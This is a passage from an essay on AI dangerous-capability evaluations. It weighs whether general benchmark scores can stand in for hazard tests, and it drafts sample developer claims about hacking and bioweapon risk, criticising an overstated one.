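But the risk from weaker models adds up. With 990 of them instead of 90, the untested group would contain 0.99 dangerous models on average, about twice as many as among the ten leaders. The estimate of 0.1% is also the least certain number in the example, because evaluators have tested weak models least. If specialist training were common and the true figure were 1%, the untested group would contain about ten dangerous models. A cheap hazard test for every model, plus thorough tests for a random sample of the weak ones, would protect against underestimating the rate and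 check the estimate.

### What a developer could write

Realists and instrumentalists could both accept a claim about a hazard test that many similar models have taken:

> The general score has predicted results on this hacking test to within eight percentage points for nine in ten general-purpose models scoring between 120 and 160. Our model is general-purpose and scores 135. We predict it will get about 10% on the test, and we consider 40% dangerous. We will review this claim in six months, or sooner if better tools appear.

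The claim is specific enough that someone could refute it by running the test. It is also limited to a stated kind of model, which would stop a developer from using it for a model trained mainly on exploit code. The 40% figure needs its own justification, and the gap below it has to be large enough to allow for later fine-tuning and better tools.

The two readings support different claims if no adequate test of the hazard exists. A realist could write:

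> Nobody can yet test this skill directly. We think it depends heavily on general ability, because the 12 most similar skills that researchers have measured all do, even in models with specialist training. We therefore expect our model to be below the danger threshold, with a 5% chance that we are wrong.

An instrumentalist could not claim this much:

> Nobody has checked whether the general score predicts this skill, so we draw no conclusion from it. We will restrict access to the model until we have tested the skill or have safeguards that would work even if the model had it.

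Neither reading justifies the shorter claim that a developer might prefer:

> Our model has a low general score, so it cannot help anyone build a biological weapon.

This leaves out who is using the model and what they already know, and "cannot" is far too strong for a statistical prediction. "Low" is also unclear, because frontier models keep improving.

A claim about the order of testing needs much less support:

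> Because this model has a low general score, we tested our stronger models first and gave this one a short automated test for each hazard. We would have run the full tests if any result had been higher than we predicted from the model's general score.

An instrumentalist can accept this because the developer still tests every hazard for which a test exists. The realist's claim about an untestable skill is the hardest to defend, and a regulator should ask how the developer arrived at 5%. The best answer would be a record of similar predictions. For example, researchers might have hidden the results for 40 other skills and used only general scores to predict which weak models would fall short. If they were wrong about five of the skills, the developer should have written at least 12%.
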